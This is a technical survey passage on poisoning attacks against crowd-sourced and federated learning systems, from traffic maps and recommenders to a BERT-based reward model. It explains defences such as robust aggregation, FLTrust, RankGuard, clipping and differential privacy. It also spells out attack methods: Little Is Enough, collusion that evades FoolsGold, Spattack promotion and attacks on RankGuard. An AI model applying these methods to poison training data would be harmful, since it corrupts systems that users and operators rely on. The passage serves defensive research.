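This protection also makes the system ignore most of what honest newcomers know at first. Suppose an honest source's proposals reduce the squared error by 0.05 on average, so its influence grows by about 5% with each checked report. It needs about 140 checked reports to grow from 0.001 to full influence. Starting at one in a million would make the limit a thousand times tighter but only double the wait, to about 280 reports. Under the rule for unlimited accounts, the millionth user would need about 570. Someone who reports a traffic jam twice a year would have almost no effect, even after many years.

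A source also earns no credit for repeating information the system already has, even if its report is true. An attacker who reports obvious facts first can therefore take the credit that honest sources would have earned.

The guarantee also requires the operator to learn the true outcomes from someone the attacker does not control. Otherwise, the fake accounts can confirm one another's reports. The limit also treats all predictions as equally important, so an attacker can earn influence by predicting jams on 1,000 quiet streets and then use it to distort predictions for the road to a hospital. Tracking influence separately for each area would reduce this problem, but honest sources would then have to earn influence in every area.

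### Paying trusted people to check

The operator can get true outcomes from people it trusts. FIRST, the system in Restuccia and colleagues' paper, divides a city into sectors and pays trusted participants, such as bus drivers or police officers, to report what they see as they move around. It uses each of their reports to check the other reports from that sector for the next few minutes. The US Geological Survey uses its own employees to check locations that volunteers add to its national map.

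For a report that nobody has checked, FIRST calculates a score for its source:

score = correct checked reports / all reports + ½ × (1 − checked reports / all reports)

and accepts the report if the score is above ½.

Restuccia and colleagues simulated traffic reports using the recorded movements of taxis in Rome. In the standard set-up, 1,200 of 2,000 users were attackers and there were 400 trusted participants. In the collusion test, groups of attackers alternated between behaving honestly and sending identical false reports about one sector. FIRST misclassified fewer than 7% of reports, whatever the number of attackers or groups, while majority voting did badly. In the on-off test without collusion, FIRST's error was at most about 6%. Colluders gain little from agreeing with one another because FIRST compares each report with a trusted one.

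However, the operator in this test paid one trusted participant for every five users, which few services could afford. Restuccia and colleagues suggest starting with enough trusted people for the worst case and reducing their number as the system learns how reliable the users are. In one simulation, this cut the number of trusted people per sector from about 0.65 to 0.4. An attacker could behave well until the operator had made that cut and then attack.

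The formula for unchecked reports also has a weakness. FIRST accepts an unchecked report if its score exceeds ½, which happens whenever more than half of the source's checked reports were correct, regardless of how many went unchecked. A source that tells the truth 11 times out of 20 can therefore expect FIRST to accept all of its unchecked lies. An attacker who can recognise the trusted participants, for instance by their buses or uniforms, can do even better by lying only where there are none. Requiring 90% of checked reports to be correct would remove most of this weakness, but it would also exclude honest people with unreliable phones.

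A trial at a computing conference in 2015 gave more realistic evidence. Through an app, 57 attendees reported which room they were in and roughly how many people were there, while three trusted people counted. About 44% of the attendees sent mostly unreliable reports, possibly because they knew the trial was a test of the system and wanted to challenge it. FIRST classified 76% of reports correctly on average, compared with 46% for majority voting. That average includes a setting where the trusted people checked every report and accuracy was 100%. FIRST still did better than the alternatives in the hardest setting, where the trusted people checked only about a quarter of the reports.

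FIRST does not solve the Sybil problem, because Restuccia and colleagues assume that the platform has already excluded fake accounts by requiring something unique to each user, such as a credit card. A new account has no checked reports and a score of ½, which they treat as a coin toss. An attacker with unlimited new accounts could expect about half of their unchecked reports to be accepted.

### Paying sources so that collusion fails

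Another approach gives colluders a reason to betray one another. In *An Incentive Mechanism for Crowd Sensing with Colluding Agents*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2018) considered taxi drivers paid to collect data. Each driver has a lowest acceptable price, which the other drivers know but the buyer does not, and the drivers can agree to ask for more.

Their mechanism breaks ties between drivers using a fixed ranking. Suppose two drivers would each accept €5 but agree to ask for €20, and the buyer can afford only one of them per round. The higher-ranked driver gets every job, so the other has a reason to ask for €19. The agreement breaks down and the price falls towards €5. The mechanism also caps the payment in each round at the remaining budget divided by the number of rounds left. Drivers therefore can't use up the money early with high bids, or hold out for one large payment at the end.

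Xu and colleagues proved that if all drivers have the same lowest price, honest bidding is a stable outcome in which every driver earns at least as much as they could by acting selfishly. The buyer then gets as much data as if the drivers' prices were public. They also proved that no mechanism can guarantee that honest bidding is stable in this sense when drivers have different lowest prices. In a simulation with five different prices, their mechanism still collected 83% of the data that a buyer who knew the prices could have collected, compared with 47% for an earlier mechanism that ignored collusion.

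These results concern collusion over prices, not false data. The buyer pays for every reading, true or not, so an operator worried about poisoning would have to make payment depend on an independent check. The mechanism also works only if the colluders have separate interests. An attacker who has registered both drivers has no reason to make one undercut the other.

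## Combining model changes from devices that may collude

Identity checks reduce the number of fake devices but rarely remove them all, so an operator still has to combine honest reports with some false ones. This is hardest when the reports are model changes, because each one can contain millions of numbers and the data used to compute it never leave the device.

### How federated learning works

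Google's Gboard keyboard uses federated learning to predict the next word and Apple's Siri uses it for speech recognition, according to *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021). Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The server sends the current model to a random selection of devices.
2. Each device trains its copy on its own data for a short time.
3. Each device subtracts the model it received from the one it now has, and sends the difference, which is its model change.
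4. The server combines the changes into one and adds it to the shared model.

A federated learning system for phones may have from thousands to billions of devices, and only a small fraction take part in each round. Banks and hospitals also use federated learning, usually in groups of up to 100 organisations that all take part in every round.

The standard way to combine the changes is a weighted average, in which each device's weight is its share of the round's training data. If the server lets devices state how much data they have, an attacker can gain weight by overstating the amount. A phone that claims 10,000 examples in a round with nine phones that have 100 each gets 92% of the weight.

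An attacker who alters only the data on a device is limited to sending model changes that training on some data could produce, while one who breaks into the app can send any numbers.

### Four rules and a worked example

Robust aggregation means combining reports by a rule that limits the effect of a minority. The following rules are the plain mean and three common alternatives, for n devices of which up to m are malicious:

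- The **mean** tolerates no attackers. If the honest changes to a parameter add up to 7, one attacker who knows this can send −7 and cancel them all.
- The **coordinate-wise median** takes the middle value for each parameter separately. It tolerates any number of attackers below half.
- The **trimmed mean** drops the m highest and m lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. It also needs m to be below half, and the operator has to choose m in advance.
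- **Krum** looks at whole changes. For each one it adds up the squared distances to the n − m − 2 nearest others, and it keeps only the change with the lowest total. It needs n to be greater than 2m + 2.

To tolerate attackers here means only that they cannot move the result as far as they like. They can still move it.

Suppose ten devices each report a change to the same parameter. Seven are honest and send 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4, which average 1.0. The other three collude to make the combined change as low as possible.

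| Rule | Colluders send −10 | Colluders send 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −2.3 | 0.88 |
| Median | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Trimmed mean, three dropped at each end | 0.825 | 0.825 |
| Krum | 0.9 or 1.1 (a tie) | 0.6 |

The robust rules work well when the colluders send −10, which pulls the mean to −2.3. If the colluders send 0.6 instead, the median and trimmed mean have the same error as before, and the plain mean is closer to the truth than any robust rule. Krum does worst because four devices now report the same value, so their distances to one another are zero.

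The number of attackers also varies from round to round. If 10% of a very large number of devices collude and the server picks ten at random, it will pick four or more colluders in about 1.3% of rounds. With four colluders, trimming three values from each end leaves one −10 in the average, which drops to about −1.9. An operator therefore has to choose an m large enough for rounds with unusually many colluders, or pick more devices per round so that the share of colluders varies less.

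### False changes within the normal range

A change of 0.6 looks normal because an honest device sent the same value. The colluders could even send 0.8 and have the same effect on the median. No check on individual values will find them, and the error of 0.15 in the median seems too small to matter.

But the error recurs every round. Suppose the server adds the median change to the parameter each round, and the honest devices' changes average a tenth of the remaining distance to the best value, with the same spread as above. The colluders always send the lowest honest value, so the median is always 0.15 below the honest average. The parameter stops moving when the median is zero and the honest average is still +0.15. It is then 1.5 short of its best value, ten times the error from a single round. It covers 88% of the distance to that stopping point in 20 rounds.

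If honest devices propose only a hundredth of the remaining distance, the final error is 15. If their data don't favor any value of the parameter, honest devices propose no correction and the error grows by 0.15 a round without limit. Colluding devices can therefore most easily move the parameters that matter least to honest users.

The colluders do not need to see the honest changes. They can train honestly on their own devices and use the results to estimate the average change and its standard deviation. This is how the "Little Is Enough" attack works, which Baruch and colleagues published in 2019. As Shejwalkar and colleagues describe it, every colluder sends

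average change + z × standard deviation

for each parameter, where z depends on the numbers of honest and malicious devices. (The sign of z can be negative. In the worked example, 0.6 is about 1.6 standard deviations below the average.)

Rules that compare whole changes are particularly vulnerable to this attack. In a typical parameter, an honest change differs from the average by about one standard deviation, in a random direction. With z = 0.5, the colluders' changes differ by only half as much, so they are closer to the average than most honest changes. When the server combines the changes, the honest differences largely cancel, but the colluders' differences add up because they all point the same way.

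Fang and colleagues (2020) designed attacks for particular rules for combining changes. Their attacker works out which way the honest changes are moving each parameter, then looks for a change in the opposite direction that the rule will still accept. Shejwalkar and colleagues report that this does more damage than Little Is Enough because it takes the rule into account. Testing against only the older attack is therefore weak evidence of how well a server resists an attacker who knows which rule it uses.

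### Honest devices that look malicious

All these rules assume that honest changes resemble one another, but people use their devices differently. Suppose a keyboard model is learning a Welsh word. Two of ten phones belong to Welsh speakers and report a change of 1.0, while nobody types the word on the other eight, which report 0. The mean is 0.2, so the model slowly learns the word. The median and trimmed mean are both 0, and Krum picks one of the eight identical changes of 0, so with any of these rules the model never learns the word, even though nobody has attacked it.

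Shejwalkar and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy by comparing rules, with no attackers present, on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, divided unevenly among 1,000 simulated devices. The mean and the trimmed mean both reached 86.6% accuracy and the median 84.2%. Krum reached only 46.9%, because it uses only one change per round. Multi-Krum, which averages several changes chosen in the same way, reached 86.2%.

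Variety among honest devices also helps attackers, because a wider spread of honest values lets more extreme false values pass as honest. An operator can reduce the spread by grouping similar devices, for instance by language, and combining changes within each group. But an attacker who controls a small minority of all phones may then control a majority of the phones set to Welsh.

### FoolsGold: penalising similar changes

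Fung and colleagues proposed FoolsGold in 2018 as a defence against one attacker with many fake devices. Fake devices with a shared goal tend to send similar changes, while honest devices with different data do not. The server adds up each device's past changes and compares the totals by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It then gives less weight to devices whose totals are very similar. Unlike the median, FoolsGold can work even when most of the devices are fake.

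Penalising similar model changes does nothing against a single attacking device, because there is no second attacker sending similar changes. It can also penalise honest devices with nearly the same data, such as the phones of people who all use the same set phrase at work.

Colluders can also avoid looking similar. Suppose three of them want to lower one parameter. They each send −1 for it and add changes to two other parameters:

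(−1, 1.41, 0), (−1, −0.71, 1.22) and (−1, −0.71, −1.22)

Any two of these changes are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is zero. The additions cancel in the sum, which is (−3, 0, 0), the same as for three identical changes of (−1, 0, 0). If each colluder repeats its own pattern in every round, the colluders' totals across rounds also stay at right angles to each other. The additions make each change 1.7 times as long, so a limit on length, covered in the next section, would reduce its effect.

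### FLTrust: comparing changes with trusted data

FLTrust (Cao et al., 2021) uses trusted reference data, a small dataset whose origin the operator controls. In each round, the server trains on this data to compute its own model change. It gives each device a trust score equal to the cosine similarity between the device's change and the server's, or zero if the similarity is negative. The server then rescales the devices' changes to the length of its own change and averages them, weighted by trust score.

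This removes huge changes and those that point the wrong way, even if most devices send them. But a change can point partly in the right direction and still do harm. Suppose the server's change is (1, 0) and seven honest devices send the same change. Three colluders send (0.6, −0.8) and get a trust score of 0.6 each. The weighted average is then about (0.92, −0.16). The first parameter still improves, but the second drops by about 0.16 each round. If the trusted data contain nothing that depends on the second parameter, the server's own change will never correct this drop.

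The same gap hurts honest users. If the trusted data are all in English, the changes from a Welsh speaker's phone may be at right angles to the server's and get no weight. The operator can add Welsh data, but has to know which groups are missing and get clean examples from each. For a keyboard, this partly defeats the purpose of federated learning, which is to learn from private text that the operator cannot collect.

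Every rule described here except the plain mean requires access to each device's change. Many systems use secure aggregation, a form of encryption that reveals only the total to the server. To use these rules, operators of such systems must give up some privacy or build the rule into the encrypted calculation.

### The dispute over production systems

Most research on these attacks assumes the attacker controls between 20% and 50% of the devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that this is absurd for a large service. Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones. The attacker would have to buy and modify phones at about $25 each, rent a network of hacked ones, or build such a network and hide it from security software. They would also need engineers to keep up with changes in the app. Anyone with that much access could make more money from stolen logins or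 ransomware.

The paper puts the realistic limit at 0.1% of devices for an attacker who alters data and 0.01% for one who breaks into the app. In a system of a billion phones, 0.01% is 100,000 phones, or $2.5 million at the paper's price of $25 each. These limits come from surveys and discussions with experts rather than measurements of real attacks, and two of the paper's four authors worked at Google, which runs such a system.

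At these shares, attacks intended to reduce overall accuracy had the following effect on plain averaging:

| Task | No attack | 0.1% of devices with altered data | 0.01% of devices with altered apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting (FEMNIST) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Photographs (CIFAR10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even the plain mean is highly robust in practice, but the last column does not support this well. They say elsewhere that a drop in accuracy from 85% to between 78% and 82% would matter to a real service and be hard to notice, and two of the drops in that column are larger. Their case for simple defences is stronger. With robust rules, an attacker with 1% of the devices reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings, and a simple limit on the size of each change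 protected the model as well as complex rules.

Operators seem to have reached a similar view. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 federated learning platforms from companies and universities. Eleven offer no robust rule, and plain averaging is the usual default.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether unrealistic assumptions exaggerate the danger. They ran six backdoor attacks against plain averaging with 100 simulated devices, ten of which took part in each round. In the idealised version, the devices were alike and reliable. In the practical one, they differed in their data, speed and connections, and the server picked them at random. Some attacks had succeeded almost everywhere in the idealised version, but their success in the practical one depended heavily on the data set and often fluctuated from round to round.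 On one set of shopping records, an attack succeeded only when ordinary accuracy collapsed, which an operator would notice. Several attacks on images and text still worked well.

Selecting ten of the 100 devices at random each round makes it difficult for an attacker to control many of those selected. To have at least four of the ten in 99% of rounds, an attacker needs about 70 devices. But Chen and colleagues overstate the protection when they call an attack in five consecutive rounds almost impossible, with a chance of 0.001%. That is the chance that one particular device is selected in all five rounds. An attacker with ten devices has at least one selected in about 67% of rounds, and in all five consecutive rounds about 13% of the time.

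Their test supports the complaint about exaggerated research, but it does not show how safe a service like Gboard is. The attackers controlled 1% to 10% of the devices, at least ten times the limit Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic, and the test used only 100 devices, far fewer than a phone service has. The published results also leave out attacks on overall accuracy, the only kind the earlier paper studied.

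The earlier paper's conclusion also depends on the operator already keeping out fake accounts. The paper says that a service with millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before it uses federated learning. The conclusion therefore holds for an app that only genuine phones can run, but not for a shop where anyone can open an account.

### Outnumbering the honest users of one item

Recommenders are the clearest exception to the argument from large numbers. In a federated recommender, each user's history stays on their device. The shared model represents each item as a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a device sends useful changes only for items its owner has used. If the server took the median over all devices, almost every item would get a change of zero, as the Welsh word did. The server therefore has to combine the changes for each item separately, using only the devices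 that report on that item.

The attacker's share then depends on the item. *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calculates it for a data set of 3,753 users from the games shop Steam. An attacker with 5% of all accounts has 197 fake ones, and 97% of the games have fewer than 200 players. The fake accounts can all report on the same unpopular game, where they will usually outnumber the real players, so the median returns the attacker's value.

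In its weakest form, their attack, Spattack, uses no information about the honest changes. The fake accounts all send the same random numbers for as many items as a very active user might have. In a test without robust rules, 3% of accounts were fake. The recommender had to rank a game the user had really played against 100 random others. It put that game in its top ten 69% of the time before the attack and 8% after it, slightly worse than guessing.

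With 5% fake accounts, stronger versions of the attack also severely damaged recommenders protected by robust rules. On a second type of recommender, the median performed worse than the mean. Zhang and colleagues explain that the median can exclude all the honest changes for an unpopular item, while the mean still includes some of them.

A different attack, also called Spattack, promotes a product to one group of people. Yan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Spattack*, give the example of health supplements for older people, whom an attacker could identify by their purchases of medicines and canes. The attack has three steps:

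1. The fake accounts use the current public model to simulate users who bought those items, and other users who did not.
2. They adjust the embedding of the promoted product so that the model recommends it to the first group but not to the second.
3. They send this adjustment as their model change.

In a set of film ratings from 6,040 users, about six malicious accounts (0.1%) were enough to put the promoted film in the top five for every user in the target group. It appeared in the top five for only 4% of other users. Average recommendation quality did not change, so an operator who monitored only that would not have detected the attack.

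The median stopped this attack on both sets of film ratings until the attacker had about 1% of the accounts. It failed on the Steam data, where users have fewer items each. The promoted game reached the top ten of every Steam user in both groups when the median was used, compared with 58% of users outside the target group when there was no defence. The median also reduced the share of successful recommendations from 7.9% to 6.2%. Trimming, Krum and Multi-Krum mostly failed even at the smaller shares of attacker accounts.

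These data sets are small, and six accounts would have far less influence on a platform with millions of users. But an unpopular item on a large platform can have very few honest reports. An operator can limit the robust rules to items with enough reports from established accounts, and leave other items unchanged or describe them by their text and category. Recommendations of new and niche items would then be worse for longer.

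### Ranking search results without a server

Some systems have no server to compare the devices. *Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems* (Gregoriadis, de Vos and colleagues, 2026) studies search engines in which every user's device keeps its own ranking model. After each search, the device updates its model using its user's clicks and sends it to a few randomly chosen devices, which blend it with their own. In the paper's simulation, 20 of 100 devices were malicious.

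Their defence, RankGuard, replaces comparison between devices with each user's own history. When a model arrives, the device checks how well it would have predicted the user's past clicks, compared with the current model. It gives less weight to clicks on results near the top of the page, which people click partly because of their position. From n past searches it then calculates

t = √n × average improvement / standard deviation of the improvement

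and gives the new model a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−4t)). Suppose a model is better by a tenth of a standard deviation over 100 searches. Then t is 1 and the new model gets 98% of the weight. If it is worse by the same amount, it gets 2%.

The following table gives ranking quality (1 is perfect) on one set of web searches after 30,000 simulated searches. A device that learned only from its own user scored 0.33, and devices assumed to know which models to reject scored 0.42.

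| Defence | Malicious users click on irrelevant results | Little Is Enough | Malicious devices reverse the learning step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| FLTrust, adapted | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| RankGuard | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The trimmed mean did worse than no defence at all under the Little Is Enough attack. Under the reversed learning step, even the adapted FLTrust, which used each user's own clicks as trusted data, left users slightly worse off than if they had not cooperated. RankGuard was also best in most of the other tests, and it needed much less computation. With 1,000 past searches, it took 0.13 seconds to evaluate a model, compared with 8 seconds for FLTrust. However, on one data set with very noisy clicks, the statistical rules did better against the malicious clickers, scoring about 0.42 to RankGuard's 0.30.

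Gregoriadis and colleagues then designed an attack on RankGuard itself. The attacker, who knows the victim's search history, trains a model to fit that history well and then changes the model in harmful directions for as long as the victim would still accept it. Users did worse under this attack than they would have alone. Testing each model on a random fifth of the history largely solved the problem, because the attacker could no longer predict the result. But the protection worked only after 80 to 150 searches per user, so new users remained exposed.

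All these attacks are meant to make rankings worse in general. Promoting one new product is easier, because a user's past clicks contain no evidence about a product the user has never seen. A model that ranks everything else almost as before has a t close to 0, which gives it a weight of about 50%. RankGuard therefore protects users against models that would have given them bad rankings in the past, but a targeted promotion could pass its test.

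## Limiting what any source can do to an update

FLTrust and RankGuard evaluate each model change before using it. An operator can also limit how far any source can move the model, without evaluating its reports. These limits apply to true reports too, so they usually make the system slower to learn real changes.

### Caps, slower learning and averaging

Suppose the map's estimate for Mill Street is correct and the learning rate η is 0.01. The acceptance region is fixed and extends 10 km/h on either side of the true average. Five phones each send ten false reports in quick succession, all at the upper edge of the region. The table compares three simple defences. The long-run column assumes that 10% of the reports the system counts are false.

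| Defence | Largest shift from the burst | Long-run shift | Reports needed to cover half of a real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 km/h | 1.0 km/h | 69 |
| Count one report per phone per minute | 0.5 km/h | 1.0 km/h | 69 |
| Reduce η to 0.001 | 0.5 km/h | 1.0 km/h | 693 |
| Show the average of the last 500 estimates | 1.0 km/h | 1.0 km/h | 346 |

The cap protects the map against this burst as effectively as a tenfold cut in the learning rate, and it discards no honest reports if honest phones send only one a minute. It also reduces the attacker's share of the reports. If the attacker's five phones sent 20 reports a minute each while 45 honest phones sent one each, the attacker would supply 69% of the reports without a cap and 10% with it.

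If honest phones normally send four reports a minute, the cap discards three quarters of their data. With 45 phones on the street, the map then takes about 92 seconds to cover half of a real change, instead of 23. Averaging each phone's reports for the minute into one would keep more information. As with other per-source limits, an attacker can evade the cap by using more phones.

Lowering the learning rate and averaging over past estimates do not require the operator to tell phones apart, but they delay real changes as well as false ones. An operator who stores a model every night could instead use the median of the last nine models. An attack that spoils up to four of them then has little effect, but a real change does not appear until the fifth night.

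Limiting how much an estimate can change in a given time also works no matter how many phones the attacker has. If the map's speed for a street can change by at most 5 km/h a minute, an attacker who supplies every report needs six minutes to lower it from 50 to 20. The same limit means the map takes eight minutes to fully reflect a real accident that cuts the speed from 50 to 10. The delay is worthwhile only if a person or an independent check can spot an attack in that time.

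### Clipping instead of rejecting

Clipping moves a report that falls outside the acceptance region to the region's edge instead of discarding it. If the region extends 10 km/h to either side of the current estimate, clipping treats a report 25 km/h below the estimate as 10 km/h below.

Clipping solves a problem from the earlier calculations, where roadworks suddenly cut the true speed from 50 to 25 km/h and the filter rejected every honest report. With η = 0.01, each honest report now lowers the estimate by 0.1 km/h, so it falls to 35 km/h after 150 reports, compared with 91 if there were no limit.

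Clipping also resists attack better than rejecting does. In the earlier table, an attacker with 25% of the reports could push a filtered estimate away without limit. Clipping keeps the honest reports that the filter dropped, and they still pull as hard as the limit allows. For honest speeds spread evenly over ±10 km/h, the average pull of the honest reports becomes (1−ν)(m − m²/(4r)), where ν is the attacker share, m the shift and r the clipping distance. The attacker with 25% then moves the estimate by only 3.7 km/h, and one with 15% moves it by 1.9 km/h instead of 4.6. Only an attacker with more than half of the reports can move it without limit. However, clipping turns any extreme value into the most harmful one allowed, so the attacker no longer has to know where the limit is.

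For model changes, the operator limits length by clipping. The server shrinks any change longer than a limit L to length L and keeps its direction. In a plain average over n devices, m attackers can then move the result by at most mL/n per round. If one of 100 devices sends a change of length 1,000, it moves the average by 10 without clipping and by 0.02 with L = 2.

If L is ten times the length of a typical honest change, each attacker can have as much influence as ten honest devices. If L is too low, unusual honest users lose influence. In the Welsh example, a limit of 0.5 would halve the changes from the two Welsh speakers' phones, so the model would learn the word at half speed, whereas with the median it never learned the word.

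### Differential privacy

Differential privacy further hides each report's remaining effect by adding random noise. Its inventors wanted to stop anyone from learning about one person's data from the result, but the method also keeps one false report from changing the result much.

A randomised learning method is ε-differentially private if, for any two training sets that differ in one item and any set S of possible models,

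P(the first training set gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(the second gives a model in S)

Here ε is a privacy setting, not the share of the data that an attacker controls. When ε is small, e^ε is close to 1, so a single item hardly changes the probability of any outcome.

Suppose the map averages 1,000 speeds between 0 and 130 km/h. Changing one report moves the average by at most 0.13 km/h. The system can add noise from a Laplace distribution whose density falls by a factor of e for every 0.13/ε km/h from its centre. Changing one report then changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. With ε = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.8 km/h, and users get this error even when nobody attacks.

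Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, worked out what this guarantees against an attacker who changes, adds or deletes k items. They measured the attacker's failure by a cost, such as the squared distance between the trained model and the one the attacker wants. Changing k items one after another applies the definition k times, so the expected cost satisfies

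cost after the attack ≥ e^(−kε) × cost without it

By the same argument, the probability of any particular harm is at most e^(kε) times what it would be without an attack. The next table gives both limits for ε = 0.1, assuming that the attacker's cost starts at 100 and that noise and honest errors alone would produce a false jam 0.1% of the time.

| False items k | Lowest possible cost | Highest possible chance of a false jam |
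|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 0.11% |
| 10 | 37 | 0.27% |
| 30 | 5.0 | 2.0% |
| 50 | 0.7 | 15% |
| 70 | 0.1 | no limit |

The protection is strong against a few false reports but disappears at 70. For a given ε, this limit depends on the number of false reports, not their share, but a larger service can raise it by choosing a smaller ε. With 10,000 speeds instead of 1,000, the same amount of noise gives ε = 0.01, and the system tolerates ten times as many false reports. Because k counts reports rather than people, the operator also needs to cap how many reports each source can send, or a single phone could send all 70.

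Many practical methods satisfy only a weaker definition, which adds a small probability δ to the right-hand side. Ma and colleagues showed that an attacker might then reduce the cost to zero. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.00001 and a cost that starts at its maximum, their formula gives no protection once there are 93 or more false items.

They also attacked two kinds of differentially private learner. The attacks worked once the attacker could alter enough items, but did less damage than the theorem allows. They suggest that differential privacy may protect better than the theorem implies. But stronger attacks may exist, so an operator should not rely on that extra protection.

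The theorem assumes that the attacker chooses the false items before the learner draws its noise. On a live map, an attacker sees each noisy estimate before sending the next report, so the theorem does not directly cover the attackers in earlier sections who react to what they see.

### When users' own devices add the noise

In the method above, the operator sees the true reports and adds the noise. Google, Apple and Microsoft have also used local differential privacy, in which each device randomises its report before sending it, so users don't have to trust the operator. This protects honest users' privacy but makes poisoning easier.

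Suppose a service wants to know which of d products people like best. In the simplest scheme, a device reports its owner's true favourite with probability p and each of the other products with probability q, where

p = e^ε / (e^ε + d − 1) and q = 1 / (e^ε + d − 1)

The server corrects for the noise by estimating the number of people who prefer a product as

(number of reports naming it − nq) / (p − q)

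where n is the number of users. With ten products and ε = 1, p is 0.232 and q is 0.085, so the server multiplies every count by about 6.8. An honest fan of a product adds 1 to its estimate on average, because the device usually names something else. A fake user skips the randomisation, always names the target and adds 6.2.

In general, a fake user has as much influence as (e^ε + d − 2)/(e^ε − 1) honest users, where d is the number of products. With 100 products and ε = 1, that is about 59. Stronger privacy (a smaller ε) therefore gives each fake user more influence, whereas it gives each false report less influence when the operator adds the noise.

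*Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation* (Zhan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who want to change an item's rank. Such an attacker only has to push the target past the item above it, so the paper's algorithms direct fake reports to where the gaps are smallest. In one simulation with ε = 1, the noise made the honest counts almost equal. The ten target items had about 1,000 reports each, and the gap to the top was about 109. With fake users equal to 5% of the genuine ones, the attacker had 5,000 reports. Even dividing them equally, at 500 per target, lifted all ten items to the top.

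Attackers did not need to know the true counts to poison this scheme. Those who knew only earlier published estimates achieved at least 90% of the full effect, and those who knew only the order of the items achieved at least 80%. Fake users who ran the randomisation honestly did much worse, because it changed most of their reports to other items. Checking that the genuine app produced each report would therefore remove most of the extra influence, but not the fake users themselves.

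Repairing the results afterwards worked less well. Zhan and colleagues tried LDPRecover, which estimates what the counts would have been without the attack. It reduced the attacker's gain only slightly, and a version given the list of targeted items still left considerable damage. An item that the attack has moved ahead of another stays ahead unless the repair removes its entire false lead.

Another solution is to have an intermediate server add the noise instead of users' devices. *Augmented Shuffle Differential Privacy Protocols for Large-Domain Categorical and Key-Value Data* (Murakami, Sei and Eriguchi, 2025) describes a design in which devices send encrypted reports without noise to this server, called the shuffler. The shuffler drops some reports at random, adds dummy ones and mixes them before the operator decrypts them. A fake user can still lie about a preference but can no longer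 gain extra influence by skipping the noise.

The users must trust the shuffler not to collude with the operator, and the encryption requires a lot of data transfer and computing. For a billion possible items, an earlier protocol of this kind would need to transfer about 100 terabits and compute for three years. Murakami and colleagues reduced this to about 260 gigabits and one day, which might suit a nightly or weekly count but not a traffic map.

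### A certificate against an attacker who watches

A certificate is a proved upper limit on the damage that any attacker within stated bounds can do. Earlier certificates covered static attackers, but Bose and colleagues derived one for a dynamic attacker, who sees the model after every update.

The next model depends only on the current model and the next item, so the sequence of models is a Markov process. The attacker therefore faces a Markov decision problem in which the states are the possible models, the actions are the false items within the acceptance region, and the goal is the highest long-run average damage. At each step the attacker gets to act with a fixed probability ν, the attacker share.

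Calculating the best attack exactly is usually impossible because there are infinitely many possible models. Duality, a standard technique in optimisation, gives an upper limit instead. The operator chooses any function λ that assigns a score to every model. The long-run average damage then cannot exceed the largest possible value, over all models and all accepted false items, of

damage now + expected score of the next model − score of the current model

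This works because the gains and losses in score cancel out over a long run, so adding them does not change the average damage. An average cannot exceed the largest value. Every choice of λ gives a valid limit, but a poor choice gives a very loose one.

For the Mill Street running mean with a fixed region, the squared error divided by η is a good score. It gives

average squared error ≤ (1−η)ν²r² + η(νr² + (1−ν)s²)

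where s is the standard deviation of honest speeds. With η = 0.01, ν = 5%, r = 10 and s = 5, the limit is 0.535, which means a typical error (the square root) of 0.73 km/h. An attacker who simply sends the highest accepted speed every time causes a typical error of 0.63. The worst possible attack therefore lies between 0.63 and 0.73, and watching the map gains the attacker at most 0.10 km/h.

The limit applies to the average over time. An error of 7 km/h for 1% of the time would also satisfy it, so the certificate alone would not rule out a short, well-timed jam. The operator also has to know the mean and spread of honest data, and the mean is exactly what the map is trying to learn. Bose and colleagues handle this by choosing the system's settings on similar data sets, to minimise

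error without an attack + κ × certificate

where κ sets how much robustness matters compared with ordinary accuracy.

### How the certificate performed

In the first experiment, the researchers estimated an average with 20 components. Their defence added random noise to every update. They tuned the shape of the noise on ten simulated data sets and tested the defence on 50 others, where they report that it did much better than no defence.

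This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's formula, in which noise can only raise the certificate. Noise that the system has already added does not confuse an attacker who sees every estimate, and it increases the squared error. Noise may have practical uses elsewhere, but this experiment is not a good reason to add it to a running mean.

The second experiment used linear classifiers to separate pairs of image classes, such as handwritten ones and sevens, with 1% to 5% of the items poisoned. Its settings were the learning rate and the penalty σ on large parameters. If every item has a length of at most 1, this penalty keeps the parameters within a distance 1/σ of zero, even if the attacker supplies every item. A stronger penalty tightens this limit but also keeps the classifier from responding strongly to real patterns.

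The researchers tried one attack that flipped labels and two that used the model's gradients to search for harmful items. The damage was always below the certificate, as it should be. But the certificate limits the hinge loss, a penalty of at least 1 for each misclassified item, rather than the error rate. A certificate of 0.2 would guarantee an error rate of at most 20%, while one of 1 or more would guarantee nothing about accuracy.

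The third experiment is the closest to a chatbot that learns from ratings. It used HelpSteer, a public collection of answers that people scored for helpfulness, correctness and other qualities. A fixed language model, BERT, turned each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, and a linear reward model learned to predict the scores from those numbers. Some learning rates and penalties left the reward model much more vulnerable than others, and the certificate could be used to identify these settings in advance. An operator can therefore compare settings before an attack, even when the guarantee is loose.

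Training a modern reward model usually updates a whole neural network, but the certificate covers only the linear layer on top of a fixed one. Bose and colleagues leave deep networks to future work. Even certifying the reward model would not certify the chatbot trained on it, because reinforcement learning searches for answers that score well and may find the few where the reward model is badly wrong.

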